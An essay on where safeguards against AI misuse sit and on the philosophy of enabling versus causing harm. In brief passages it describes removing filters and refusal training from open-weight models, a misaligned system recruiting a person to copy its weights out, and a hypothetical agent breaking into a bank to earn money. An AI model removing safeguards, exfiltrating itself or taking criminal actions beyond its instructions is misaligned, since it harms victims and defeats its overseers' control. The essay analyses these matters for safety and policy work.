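# Where to place safeguards against AI misuse: models, access and deployment

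## How an AI capability reaches the person who uses it

Safeguards against AI misuse are measures that make it harder for people to deliberately cause harm with artificial intelligence. Developers build some of them into the AI system itself. Others limit who can have an account or monitor what users type, and a few don't involve AI, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders. A safeguard's location matters because it determines who can remove it and how. The possible locations are easiest to see by following how an AI system's abilities reach a user. Access to these abilities makes some harms possible, but it doesn't determine whether anyone commits them.

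The model is at the centre of the system. A language model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, or parameters. Engineers set the weights by training, which means running huge amounts of text through the program and adjusting the weights until its predictions improve. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples, which changes the model's behaviour without training it again from scratch.

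The finished weights are a set of files. Anyone with these files and powerful enough computers can run the model. Everyone else has to send requests to a host, who keeps it running for others to use. Hosts often rent machines in large data centres, which is called cloud computing.

### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a programmer at a firm that sells booking software to clinics asks a coding assistant to find and fix the security flaws in a piece of code. The assistant comes from an application builder, a company that writes software around someone else's model. The model belongs to its developer, and the machines it runs on may belong to a cloud provider. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) treats this division as a feature of the stage at which people use models, when the party that trained a model is generally not the one that serves it, and the user is a third party.

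The programmer first signs in to the assistant, whose builder has a separate account with the developer, so the developer may know who the builder is but not who the programmer is. OpenAI recommends (but does not require) that builders attach a hash, a scrambled version of each user's name or email address, to every request so that somebody can trace abuse to one person. Some models have stricter access requirements. Before using GPT-6 Cyber, a customer has to set up its project and a list of approved network addresses with OpenAI.

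The request then passes through the API, the interface through which users send text to a model and receive text back while the model's weights stay on the provider's computers. An input filter may check the request before it reaches the model. This filter is usually a classifier, a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as permitted and prohibited. Separate classifiers for requests and answers are now standard around frontier models, the most capable ones, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

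A classifier's results can also affect the customer's account. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If a customer organisation's requests are repeatedly rated high-risk, it gets an error and a warning email, and it loses access if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days. For suspicious security traffic, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation if the builder sent no user identifiers. If the builder did send them, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review.

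The model then runs on the programmer's sentence, her code and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precedes the conversation and is normally hidden from the user. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how developers also fine-tune models to decline dangerous requests, so a refusal can come from the model's weights as well as from a filter. If the model produces an answer, an output filter may still block it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that an extra automated check can delay an answer or stop it from appearing, and that a notice of such a check does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

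So far the clinic software is exactly as it was. To change it, the assistant needs a tool, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the hand-over step by step:

1. The builder gives the model a list of operations, with the form that each one's inputs must take.
2. The model outputs a structured request, which consists of a tool's name and the inputs for it. The model runs nothing itself.
3. The builder's own code reads that request, performs the operation and sends back the result.
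4. The model produces its next output from the result, and the cycle repeats until it gives a final answer or stops for another reason.

Anthropic's servers run a few tools, including web search, and can do several searches before the builder's application receives anything. OpenAI says that for functions in its own API, the application's code takes the actions that the model suggests. An agent is a model that has tools and can take a series of actions towards a goal.

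The programmer's agent might read a file, run a test, rewrite forty lines and save them. Saving changes the programmer's files, and the agent could do it because the builder allowed it to. The builder could have required approval first. With many requests, the software never takes an action like this because the user does the last part by hand. Someone who reads an answer about chemistry and then uses it in a laboratory doesn't need the software's permission to do so.

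### The same request on a downloaded model

Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of release options, from systems for a company's internal use, through hosted and API access, to releases of weights, data and code together.

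Suppose the programmer downloads such a model from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and runs it on her firm's own machines. She types the same sentence. Her request doesn't pass through a developer account, an API or the developer's classifiers. She writes the system prompt herself or leaves it out. The weights are still there, with any tendency to refuse requests that the developer trained into them, and so are the tools and the action at the end.

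The developer may have included a filter with the download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, think such filters are well worth releasing but trivial for the user to disable. Clifford estimates that disabling one takes a few lines of code. The user can also fine-tune the model's weights to remove its trained refusals, though the effort required varies.

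A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Hugging Face could stop offering the file, but copies already downloaded would keep working.

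None of this puts a frontier model on every laptop. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and fine-tune. They conclude that the risk at the frontier sits mainly with well-resourced actors. But they also describe a way round: one skilled team can strip out the safeguards and upload the result, and then ordinary users only have to download it. (Those users still need machines that can run it, or a host willing to.)

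Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of downloading the files. The host can then reintroduce accounts, an API and filters. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that services running models online monitor their use and enforce their terms, but acknowledges that monitoring may be infeasible once people run copies on their own devices. It also notes that it is unclear how many users prefer the hosted version.

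| Step | Who controls it when the developer hosts the model | Who controls it after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developer | Anyone with a copy |
| Account and permission | Developer, and the application builder for its own users | Model-hosting site, at the moment of download only |
| Computers | Developer or cloud provider | User, or the cloud provider that rents machines to the user |
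| Input and output filters | Developer, with extra ones from the application builder | User |
| Tools | Application builder, or the developer for tools on its own servers | User |
| Action in the world | User, application builder and whoever guards the affected system | User and whoever guards the affected system |

The right-hand column assumes that the user runs the model and sets up its tools. If an application builder downloads the weights and offers a service instead, most of the user's entries apply to the builder.

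### Why the request does not show the intent

A man who stole the code from one of the clinics could have typed exactly the same sentence as the programmer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a nearly identical example, noting that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may be the start of a repair or a break-in. The text of the request doesn't show who owns the code, whether the owner agreed, or what the person will do with the answer. Asking for a reason helps only a little, since a thief can just as easily claim to be an employee.

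Security specialists call such a capability dual-use because it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The term classically contrasted civilian with military uses. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, Williams-Jones, a bioethicist writing about research, finds that contrast far too simple. He values the idea of dual use because it shifts attention from what people meant to do to who can notice a risk and act on it. This applies well to a company that hosts a model, which cannot inspect users' intentions but can check their identities and see patterns across many requests.

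OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials. When a request does not reveal the user's intent, the company relies on other information. Its rules for trusted users allow lawful, authorised security work but treat the same dual-use activity as abuse if the intent is malicious, so applicants have to say who they are and what they want the model for. *Request Daybreak Access*, the application page for OpenAI's programme for vetted companies and security practitioners, asks for further identification and professional details, and acknowledges that these measures will probably not prevent all misuse.

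### Catastrophic misuse, accidents and disobedient systems

Most misuse of AI is on the scale of ordinary crime. Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale, though laws draw the threshold in different places. The important word is "deliberate", and a power cut shows why. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the safety plan of Google DeepMind, separate the following cases by asking who, if anyone, is the adversary:

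- **Misuse.** A hacker instructs an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. The user is the adversary.
- **Mistake.** An agent that runs the grid overloads a line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. There is no adversary.
- **Misalignment.** The system causes harm that it knows its developer did not intend. Here the AI is the adversary.

Shah and colleagues add structural risks, which are harms that arise between many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) groups the risks differently. It keeps malicious use separate but puts unreliable systems and loss of control together under malfunctions. The categories overlap in both schemes. For example, Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights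 out of the company.

Shah and colleagues also define misuse as going against the developer's intent. That suits a company guarding its own API, but it excludes a government that builds a model to attack someone, so the broader definition is better here.

Separating these problems matters in practice because solving one can worsen another. For example, a malicious user would want a perfectly obedient system. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although they think some approaches could in principle avoid this.

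### Four places for a safeguard

When a request fails, the user often cannot tell whether training, a filter or an account rule stopped it. We can distinguish these safeguards by asking what someone would have to change to remove each one.

Refusal training changes the model's weights, which makes it a **model-level safeguard**. To make a version of GPT-5.4 that was more permissive about security work, OpenAI fine-tuned a separate variant, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Model-level safeguards are part of the model file, so a programmer who downloads an open-weight model gets them too, at least until someone retrains it.

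An identity check is an **access-level safeguard**. It fails when someone gains access to the model without passing it, say by borrowing a colleague's login, even though the weights and filters haven't changed. Security that protects unpublished weights from theft is also an access-level safeguard, because it too controls who can use the model. Shah and colleagues list access restrictions beside monitoring as system-level measures. They fail in different ways, though, since a borrowed login gets around access restrictions but leaves monitoring running.

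An output filter is a **deployment-level safeguard** because removing it means editing the software around the model. The system prompt and the limits on an agent's tools belong to the same class. Partnership on AI discusses content filters under the heading of durable model-level safeguards, but anyone who runs the model can remove a separate filter without changing the model's weights. The same is true of filters that use activation probing to read the model's internal calculations instead of its text.

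The screening of DNA orders happens outside AI systems. Laboratories buy made-to-order DNA from specialist manufacturers, and a manufacturer that screens compares each order with sequences known to be dangerous before making anything. Removing this check would mean changing what the manufacturer does, so it is a **downstream safeguard**, a defence at a later step that the harm must pass through. It remains one even if the manufacturer also checks the buyer's identity, because that check controls who may buy DNA. The manufacturer receives the same order whether the customer planned it with a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook. Tse and colleagues list mandatory sequence checks among the measures that make a society more resilient to harm from AI.

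## Enabling a harm and determining it

A fire started by striking a match needs both the match and the oxygen in the air. Almost everybody would still say that the match caused the fire and that the oxygen only made it possible. People tend to think about AI misuse in the same way. If a man uses a hosted model to help him shut down a hospital's computers, his decision seems to be the cause of the harm, while the model, his account and the servers seem only to have made it possible.

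Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have all tried to say what this difference consists of, and they use different words for it. The following pair of definitions is a stipulation that borrows from all of them:

- An **enabling condition** makes a harm possible or easier but leaves open whether it happens and what form it takes.
- A **determining condition** settles, given the enabling conditions, whether the harm happens and what form it takes. Typically it is a person's decision to cause the harm.

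The words "given the enabling conditions" are needed because a decision alone is not enough to cause the harm. The man fails if he has no tools or if the hospital's defences work, so a missing defence is also an enabling condition. The definitions also cover both whether the harm happens and what form it takes. One person usually decides both, but some AI systems separate the two decisions.

### Equally necessary conditions

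In 1843 the philosopher John Stuart Mill denied that causes differ in kind from conditions. He argued that an event results from a set of factors that are each necessary and together sufficient, and that each factor has the same logical relation to the event. He thought it capricious to pick out one of them as "the cause". *Causes versus enabling conditions* (Cheng and Novick, 1991) illustrates the problem with a plane crash. A faulty part and gravity were both necessary for the crash, but investigators would not name gravity as the cause.

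The philosopher Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary, since an overturned oil stove could also have set the house on fire. It wasn't sufficient either, since the fire also needed something flammable nearby and no sprinkler in the right spot. What the experts mean, Mackie suggests, is that the short circuit was an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a set of conditions that was itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the fire. The initials of these words give the name INUS condition. In symbols, A is an INUS condition of a result P if

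(A and X) or Y

is necessary and sufficient for P, while neither A nor X is sufficient alone. X stands for the other conditions that A needs, and Y for all the other ways in which P could come about.

In the hospital case, A could be access to the hosted model. X would then include the man's decision and the hospital's weak defences, and Y would include every attack that doesn't use this model. But A could equally be his decision, with access to the model moved into X. Both are INUS conditions, so we can't use Mackie's definition to decide which of them determines the harm.

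Mackie points out that a cause may be replaceable, because some other factor might combine with the same conditions to produce the same result. On his account, if an attacker used a hosted model, that model was part of what caused the attack, even if the attacker could have downloaded a different one. A developer would therefore be mistaken to claim that its model played no part. The availability of another model only affects how much good it would have done to withhold the hosted one.

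One way to break the tie between match and oxygen is to ask how likely each is to start a fire in a place that doesn't have it yet. The computer scientist Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, measures this with the probability of sufficiency, or PS:

PS(X) = P(Y would occur if X were present | X and Y are both absent)

In a room with no lit match and no fire, striking a match will start a fire if the room has oxygen, which it nearly always does. In a room with no oxygen and no fire, letting oxygen in will start a fire only if somebody happens to be striking a match. If the two factors are independent, PS(match) is about equal to the probability of oxygen, and PS(oxygen) is about equal to the probability of a struck match. PS(match) is far higher because oxygen is common and match-striking is rare.

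The same calculation works for access and intention. Suppose, far too simply, that an attack happens whenever a person has both a capable model and the intention to attack, and that 90% of people have the model and one in a million has the intention (both numbers are invented). Giving a randomly chosen person the intention then leads to an attack with probability 0.9, while giving them the model does so with probability 0.000001. This matches the intuition that access only enables. But the second number is a probability per person, and giving the model to another hundred million people would still produce about a hundred attackers. Access can therefore matter a great deal in total even when it is very unlikely to lead to harm by any one person.

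### What people compare when they name a cause

Pearl's scores depend on which factor is rare, and that can change. Cheng and Novick report an example from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who imagined a laboratory that takes special care to keep oxygen out of an experiment. If oxygen gets in and a fire starts, it makes sense to say the oxygen caused the fire. Hart and Honoré thought people pick out causes by contrasting abnormal conditions with normal ones, and free, deliberate human acts with everything else.

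An AI company that keeps a dangerous model's weights private is in the same position as the laboratory. If somebody leaks the weights and an attack follows, the leak looks like a cause of the attack. If the weights had been on a public website for years, people would probably treat their availability as a background condition rather than a cause, even though the weights helped the attacker just as much.

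Cheng and Novick doubt that normality is the right explanation. A virus counts as the cause of a disease however common the virus is, and people say that sunlight causes skin cancer although sunlight is everywhere and the cancer is rare. In their view, anyone who asks for a cause has a particular set of cases in mind, which they call the focal set, and looks for whatever makes a difference within it. They measure that difference as

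ΔP = P(effect | factor present) − P(effect | factor absent)

Someone who asks what caused a forest fire compares the day of the fire with days when the same forest didn't burn. Fires are more common on days with lightning, so lightning has a positive ΔP and counts as a cause. Oxygen's ΔP is undefined, because the forest never has a day without it. Oxygen counts as an enabling condition because it makes a difference in other sets of cases, such as experiments with and without air. The stones on the forest floor make no difference in any set, so they are irrelevant.

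To test this against the normality theory, Cheng and Novick gave 78 students two stories about plants. In one, corn grew only in the fields with rich soil, while all the fields got the same water and sunlight. In the other, dandelions grew only in the sunny parts of a yard, while the soil and water were the same throughout. Among the students who understood the comparisons as intended, 90% called soil nutrients a cause of the corn's growth, but only 7% called them a cause of the dandelions' growth. For sunlight, the figures were 12% for the corn and 93% for the dandelions. The pattern held both when rich soil or sunlight was common in the area and when it was rare, which is hard to explain if people just look for something abnormal.

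In another experiment, with 76 students, the person asking about the plants was either the gardener's mother or an alien who knew very little about plants. More students mentioned sunlight to the alien (26%) than to the mother (5%). But about a fifth of each group called sunlight a cause, so what people think is worth mentioning differs from what they think is the cause.

Two people can correctly name different causes of the same AI-assisted attack. A police officer compares the attacker with the chatbot's other customers. They all had the chatbot, so his intention made the difference. A developer deciding whether to release the chatbot compares a world that has it with a world that doesn't, and in that comparison the chatbot itself may make the difference. An enabling condition can therefore have a large effect.

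Cheng and Novick deliberately leave out Hart and Honoré's other contrast, between free human acts and everything else, because they are studying causes, not responsibility. Their theory explains why the police officer's account omits the hosting, but it gives a free decision no special status.

### Three questions about infrastructure

Together, these theories suggest three questions to ask about any piece of enabling infrastructure, though they don't provide a single test. Enabling infrastructure means the models, interfaces, hosting, computing power and tools through which a person gets and uses an AI capability.

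The question of whether a tool is replaceable comes from Mackie's point that another factor could do the same job. Taking one tool away changes little if an attacker can easily switch to another. How much it changes has to be measured, and the answer can differ between an expert and a beginner.

Tools differ in how specifically they shape a harm. The philosopher James Woodward calls the underlying idea causal specificity. A radio's power switch and its tuning dial both affect what a listener hears, but the switch only turns the sound on or off, while each position of the dial brings in a different station. The more closely the details of a harm depend on the details of a tool, the more the tool resembles the dial.

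One question, from Hart and Honoré, is whether the harm still depends on someone's free choice. If someone still has to decide to do harm, and could decide otherwise, the infrastructure leaves open whether the harm happens. Freedom comes in degrees, so the answer isn't always yes or no.

### From cloud hosting to agents

Suppose again that a man wants to shut down a hospital's computers, and that he rents an ordinary server from a cloud company to run his software. He could easily replace the server, because many companies rent them out. It could run a payroll as well as an attack, and using a different one would change neither his target nor his method. He also still has to decide to attack. General cloud hosting is therefore an enabling condition on every count. The case is weaker on replaceability if he wants to run one of the largest open-weight models, because he has fewer hosts to choose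 from.

He might instead ask a general chatbot how hospital networks work. Whether he could find the answer elsewhere depends on the question. A textbook covers the basics, but it can't explain what went wrong in his particular attempt. The chatbot also shapes the harm more than a server does, because different answers would lead him to do different things. Much of that influence is his own, since the answers depend on his questions. But if he asks something vague and gets back a method he would never have thought of, part of the harm's form comes from the model. He still has to carry out the attack and can stop at any point, so the chatbot is an enabling condition, though a less clear-cut one than the server.

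Suppose someone fine-tunes an open-weight model for the single task of attacking the kind of software hospitals use, and puts it online. An attacker could replace his copy with another, but that isn't a real alternative, because every copy comes from the same fine-tuning. The maker also determined much of the harm's form, since anyone who uses the model for what it does best will attack a hospital in roughly the same way. The attacker still chooses whether to attack and which hospital to target, so the phrase "enabling but not determining" is only half true of this model.

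Pearl's measure is also much lower for a general chatbot than for a model built to attack hospitals. Very few chatbot users want to attack a hospital, so giving the chatbot to one more person is very unlikely to lead to an attack. Some of the people who seek out the hospital-attacking model may want to test a hospital's defences, but suppose that a third intend a real attack. If the tool and the intention are enough, as assumed earlier, each extra download has about a one-in-three chance of leading to an attack. The harm still depends on the user's free choice, but the maker could foresee that choice.

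An agent that chooses the means itself can be more than an enabling condition. If the man tells it to shut down the hospital and leaves the rest to it, he settles whether there will be an attack, but the agent settles much of its form, such as which systems to disable. Now suppose a user asks an agent to earn some money, and it breaks into a bank. The user chose neither the crime nor the method, and no human decided to do harm. The agent's selection of the break-in settled both whether the harm happened and how, which makes it a determining condition. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can choose freely, but the definition of a determining condition doesn't require free choice.

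The server that runs the agent is still only an enabling condition, because it would run any other program just as well. The term "enabling condition" can apply to one part of a system but not another, and a design change can make it apply again. If the agent has to ask for approval before each action, the user sees the break-in coming and can refuse it, so the harm again depends on a human choice. That only helps if the user reads and understands the request.

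### How people judge a bank hack by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked members of the public in the UK and the US about a bank hack almost exactly like this one. Across five studies, each participant read a short fictional vignette, usually one in which an AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at Zonda National Bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how far it could foresee the outcome. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution.

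In the first study, 50 people read that Brown asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI decided by itself to hack the bank. On average, they rated the AI's causality at 80.4 and Brown's at 42.2. Carro and Lagnado then varied the AI's autonomy. At low autonomy, Brown orders the AI to get the money by breaking into the bank. At medium autonomy, he asks only for money, as before. At high autonomy, he only mentions his political projects, and the AI decides both to seek influence and to hack the bank for funds. Later studies added the AI's developer to the story, or divided the AI into a language model that plans the steps and an "agentic tool" that carries them out.

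| Version of the story | Participants | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | 54 | 82.0 | 62.2 | not in story |
| Medium autonomy | 56 | 50.9 | 79.5 | not in story |
| High autonomy | 52 | 48.0 | 78.1 | not in story |
| Low, with developer | 81 | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| Medium, with developer | 78 | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| Low, AI divided | 80 | 88.7 | language model 51.8, tool 56.7 | not in story |
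| Medium, AI divided | 80 | 25.0 | language model 68.7, tool 78.4 | not in story |

*Average causality ratings, from 0 to 100.*

These figures come from the paper's tables where possible, because parts of its text are unreliable. The results paragraph for the developer study is copied from the one for the divided AI and discusses an agentic tool that isn't in the developer story. The paper also reports recruiting 159 people for the autonomy study but lists 162 in the final groups. Neither error changes the broad pattern, but both are reasons not to rely on small differences.

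The low-autonomy ratings closely resemble the case of the match and the oxygen. Participants thought the losses about equally unlikely without Brown (24.0) and without the AI (21.8), with no statistically significant difference, yet they rated Brown as much more of a cause. When the AI chose the hack itself, they rated the AI as more of a cause than Brown. Raising the AI's autonomy from medium to high did not significantly change the ratings for either.

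Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal largely to autonomy, but their stories also vary the user's intent. Brown orders a crime in the low-autonomy story and has no criminal plan in the medium-autonomy one, so his rating may have dropped because he was innocent rather than because the AI was more autonomous. None of the stories has a user who wants a crime committed and leaves the choice of method entirely to the AI, although this is a likely form of misuse with a capable agent.

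Another study, with 160 people, swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI explicitly told him to hack the bank, participants rated his causality at 84.4 and the AI's at 56.3. When it told him only to make money, they rated his at 92.7 and the AI's at 27.4. So when both parties intended the crime, people rated the human higher whether he gave the order or followed it. This fits Hart and Honoré's idea that people give free human acts a special place when explaining events.

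The developer's ratings were high in both versions, even though the developer was far removed from the bank. But the developer is at fault in both stories. In one, it found during testing that the system could suggest ways to attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it skipped proper security tests. Neither version has a careful developer, so we can't tell from the ratings what people think of releasing a model in itself. In the medium-autonomy story, adding the developer lowered the user's rating from 50.9 to 38.1 but didn't significantly change the AI's.

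When the AI was divided into a language model and an agentic tool, participants at medium autonomy rated the tool as somewhat more of a cause than the model, 78.4 against 68.7 (p = 0.026, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if people saw no difference). At low autonomy, the gap between 56.7 and 51.8 wasn't significant (p = 0.167). Carro and Lagnado conclude that dividing the AI lowers its rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the rating for the language model alone. The average of the two parts is about 73.5, and the tool alone was rated almost as high as the undivided AI.

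The user's drop from 50.9 to 25.0 doesn't have that problem. But Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and their average ages were about 38 and 45, so something other than the story could explain part of the drop.

As Carro and Lagnado make clear, all of these measure lay judgement, and what people judge to be the cause may not be what settled the outcome. In the medium-autonomy story with the divided AI, for example, the language model turns a vague request for money into a plan to hack a bank, and the tool carries out the plan. By the definition of a determining condition, the language model settled the form of the harm, but participants gave the tool the higher rating, probably because it was closer to the stolen money.

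### Conditions that matter when nobody intends harm

In the low-autonomy story with a developer, participants thought the losses fairly likely even without Brown (58.8 out of 100), and much less likely without the AI (23.8) or the developer (28.7). They may have seen Brown as replaceable. Millions of people use the system in the story, so if it can rob banks, somebody else might well have tried it. Participants still rated Brown highest for causality.

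Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that discussions of misuse and accidents tend to focus on the last step before the harm, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. In many situations, they argue, changing what one person does would leave the risk about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow. They call their approach a structural perspective because it looks at the environment and incentives under which people build and use technology.

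One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's examples is the European railway system before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, countries had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this contributed to the outbreak and scale of a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as intended, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians debate how important the railways were, so the case is better used to illustrate the mechanism than to prove it.

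They describe a similar possibility for AI and nuclear weapons. A country that is sure it could strike back after a nuclear attack has less reason to strike first. If AI made it easier to find that country's submarines and missiles, its leaders might fear losing the ability to strike back and feel pressure to act early in a crisis. The fighting might not involve any AI. This case complicates the question about free choice, because a leader's decision stands between the AI and the war, but that decision is hardly free if waiting looks fatal. A technology can contribute to harm by narrowing people's choices as well as by giving them the means to act.

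Incentives also affect how safe AI systems are. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had turned the brake off. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that overly sensitive braking would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that more and better engineers might have helped, but that the pressure to take risks would have remained.

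The avalanche comparison works well for harms like online fraud, where so many people are willing to try that stopping one of them changes little. But the number of people who want to carry out a mass-casualty attack and could succeed may be very small. If so, stopping one of them could remove much of the risk, and the attacker's own decision deserves more attention than the structural view gives it. The comparison starts to fit better if that number grows because a capable model reaches many more people.

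Developers, like attackers, can be replaceable. The developer in Carro and Lagnado's low-autonomy story released its system to get ahead of competitors, and if it had held back, one of them might have released something similar. In such a market, one developer's restraint would change little, even though the public gets the capability only because developers release it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in these situations, changing everyone's behaviour together through shared norms and institutions is often the most effective policy and sometimes the only effective one.

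## Whether those who enable a harm are responsible for it

Suppose the man who wants to shut down a hospital's computers succeeds with the help of a hosted model, and patients die. Their families might sue the model's provider, which has more money than he does. The provider could defend itself with an argument that also comes up in disputes about guns, telephone networks and file sharing:

1. The tool is general, with a great many lawful uses.
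2. A user who was free, and who knew what he was doing, chose to use it for harm.
3. His choice breaks the link between the provider and the harm.
4. So the provider is not responsible for the harm.
5. So the provider had no duty to guard against it.

Providers rarely put all of this in one place, but parts of it are common. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of the contracts users accept when signing up for generative-AI services, found that these contracts make users entirely responsible for their inputs, including for judging whether an input infringes copyright.

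The provider could be right that it isn't to blame for the deaths but wrong that it had no duty to take precautions.

### What a general purpose excuses

Most people accept that general tools deserve some leniency. A shop that sells a kitchen knife usually isn't to blame for a stabbing, but it is harder to say why. In *Moral and Legal Responsibility for General-Purpose Technologies*, Grimmelmann and Widder ask why a technology's other uses should override its harmful ones. They argue that generality is a persuasive defense in some circumstances but not in others, so a company can't clear itself of responsibility just by calling its product general-purpose.

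Generality can make a harm hard to foresee. The developer of a system for reading X-rays knows what its customers will do with it, and often builds it with them. But many of the final uses of a general model are hard or impossible for its developer to foresee, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025). The paper links this difficulty to a general aversion to making the creators of such systems liable for downstream harm, as long as the systems have substantial lawful uses.

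Developers can more plausibly claim that they didn't foresee a strange misuse than a catastrophic one. Large developers assess whether their models could help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and OpenAI sorts live requests by risk. A company that looks for a danger has foreseen it, even if it doesn't know which customer will attack or when. A fire insurer likewise knows that some houses will burn without knowing which ones.

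Generality also comes in degrees, and a later developer can remove most of it, for example by fine-tuning a model to attack hospital software. The European Union's AI Act partly reflects this. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* explains, a company that substantially modifies a system it is using, or changes the system's purpose, legally becomes a provider, so it can't excuse itself simply by citing the generality of the original.

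Another argument for leniency is about the consequences of liability. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that if the creators of general-purpose tools were liable, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could create them. He wanted regulators to focus on uses in high-risk areas such as healthcare and critical infrastructure. If he is right about the effect, lawmakers have a reason not to impose liability, but the provider could still be to blame. His proposal also works better for software that a hospital buys, which a regulator can inspect, than for attacks, because attackers won't seek a regulator's approval.

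### Whether the user's choice breaks the link

Catastrophic misuse is deliberate by definition, so the user has usually chosen the harm. He has chosen fewer of the details if an agent picked the method or a chatbot suggested one he would never have found. *Terms of (Ab)Use* argues that a contract that puts all the liability on the user ignores how the company trained the model and set up the service, because an output depends on both the user's input and a model that the company alone determines. A user who unknowingly receives a copied passage also has no way of checking what the company trained its model on. The hospital attacker can't plead ignorance in this way, because he knows what he is trying to do.

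It is more doubtful that the misuser's choice breaks the link between the enabler and the harm. Hart and Honoré thought that people give free, deliberate acts a special place when they name causes, but one person can be fully responsible without relieving others of responsibility. If a shopkeeper sells a gun to a man who has just announced that he will shoot his wife, the husband is fully to blame for the murder, and the shopkeeper is also to blame. The shopkeeper's position is so bad because he knew about this particular customer, whereas a model provider usually knows only that a few of its many customers are dangerous.

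Sometimes there is a good reason to hold only the customer responsible. The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, quotes an opinion that a railway had no right to refuse passengers because its staff knew they were going to a bookmaker's house to gamble. The blog argues that making telephone companies and railways responsible for what their customers did would give them a power to censor private conduct that they shouldn't have. These companies were common carriers, which have to serve anyone who pays, and courts reasoned that they weren't responsible for conduct they had no power to censor.

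Model providers already write rules about acceptable use, refuse requests and close accounts, so the carriers' excuse doesn't fit them as it stands. The worry behind it is still serious, because a company that has to answer for what its users do has a reason to read more of what they write and to refuse more of their requests. That is a drawback to weigh when deciding on safeguards, and it can be a reason to limit liability even where a provider was careless.

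### Removing an obstacle

Moral philosophers approach the same problem by distinguishing doing harm from allowing it. Many hold that doing harm is harder to justify. For example, you can't break a stranger's arm to save your own, but it seems more acceptable to let his arm break if that is the only way to save yours.

It isn't obvious where enabling a harm belongs. Philippa Foot, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* explains, treated a harm as the end of a sequence of events and asked how a person is related to that sequence. If a cart rolls down a hill and injures a man called Tom, someone else could be involved in any of these ways:

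- **Initiating:** she pushes the cart down the hill.
- **Sustaining:** she gives it another push when it would otherwise have stopped.
- **Enabling:** she takes away a rock that would have stopped it.
- **Forbearing to prevent:** she could put a rock in its way but doesn't.

Foot counted starting or sustaining a harm as doing harm, and enabling a harm or choosing not to prevent it as allowing harm. She based the moral difference on rights, holding that people's right against interference is generally stronger than their right to help.

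Samuel Rickless also argues that enabling a harm is morally equivalent to allowing it. On this view, it matters that whoever took the rock away didn't set the cart rolling. Jeff McMahan, Kadri Vihvelin and Terrance Tomkow instead think many cases of enabling harm are morally no different from doing it. In one of McMahan's cases, a man jumps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a net under him and runs off to help others, but the man's enemy pulls the net away. It would be strange to say that the enemy only let him die.

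Fiona Woollard suggests that when someone removes a barrier to harm, it can matter who owns the barrier. In her view, the removal normally just provides a condition for the harm, but it can become part of the harmful sequence if the barrier belongs to the victim. By this test, a provider that switches off its own filter would probably be allowing harm, while an engineer who switches off the firewall of a hospital that is the victim would be doing harm.

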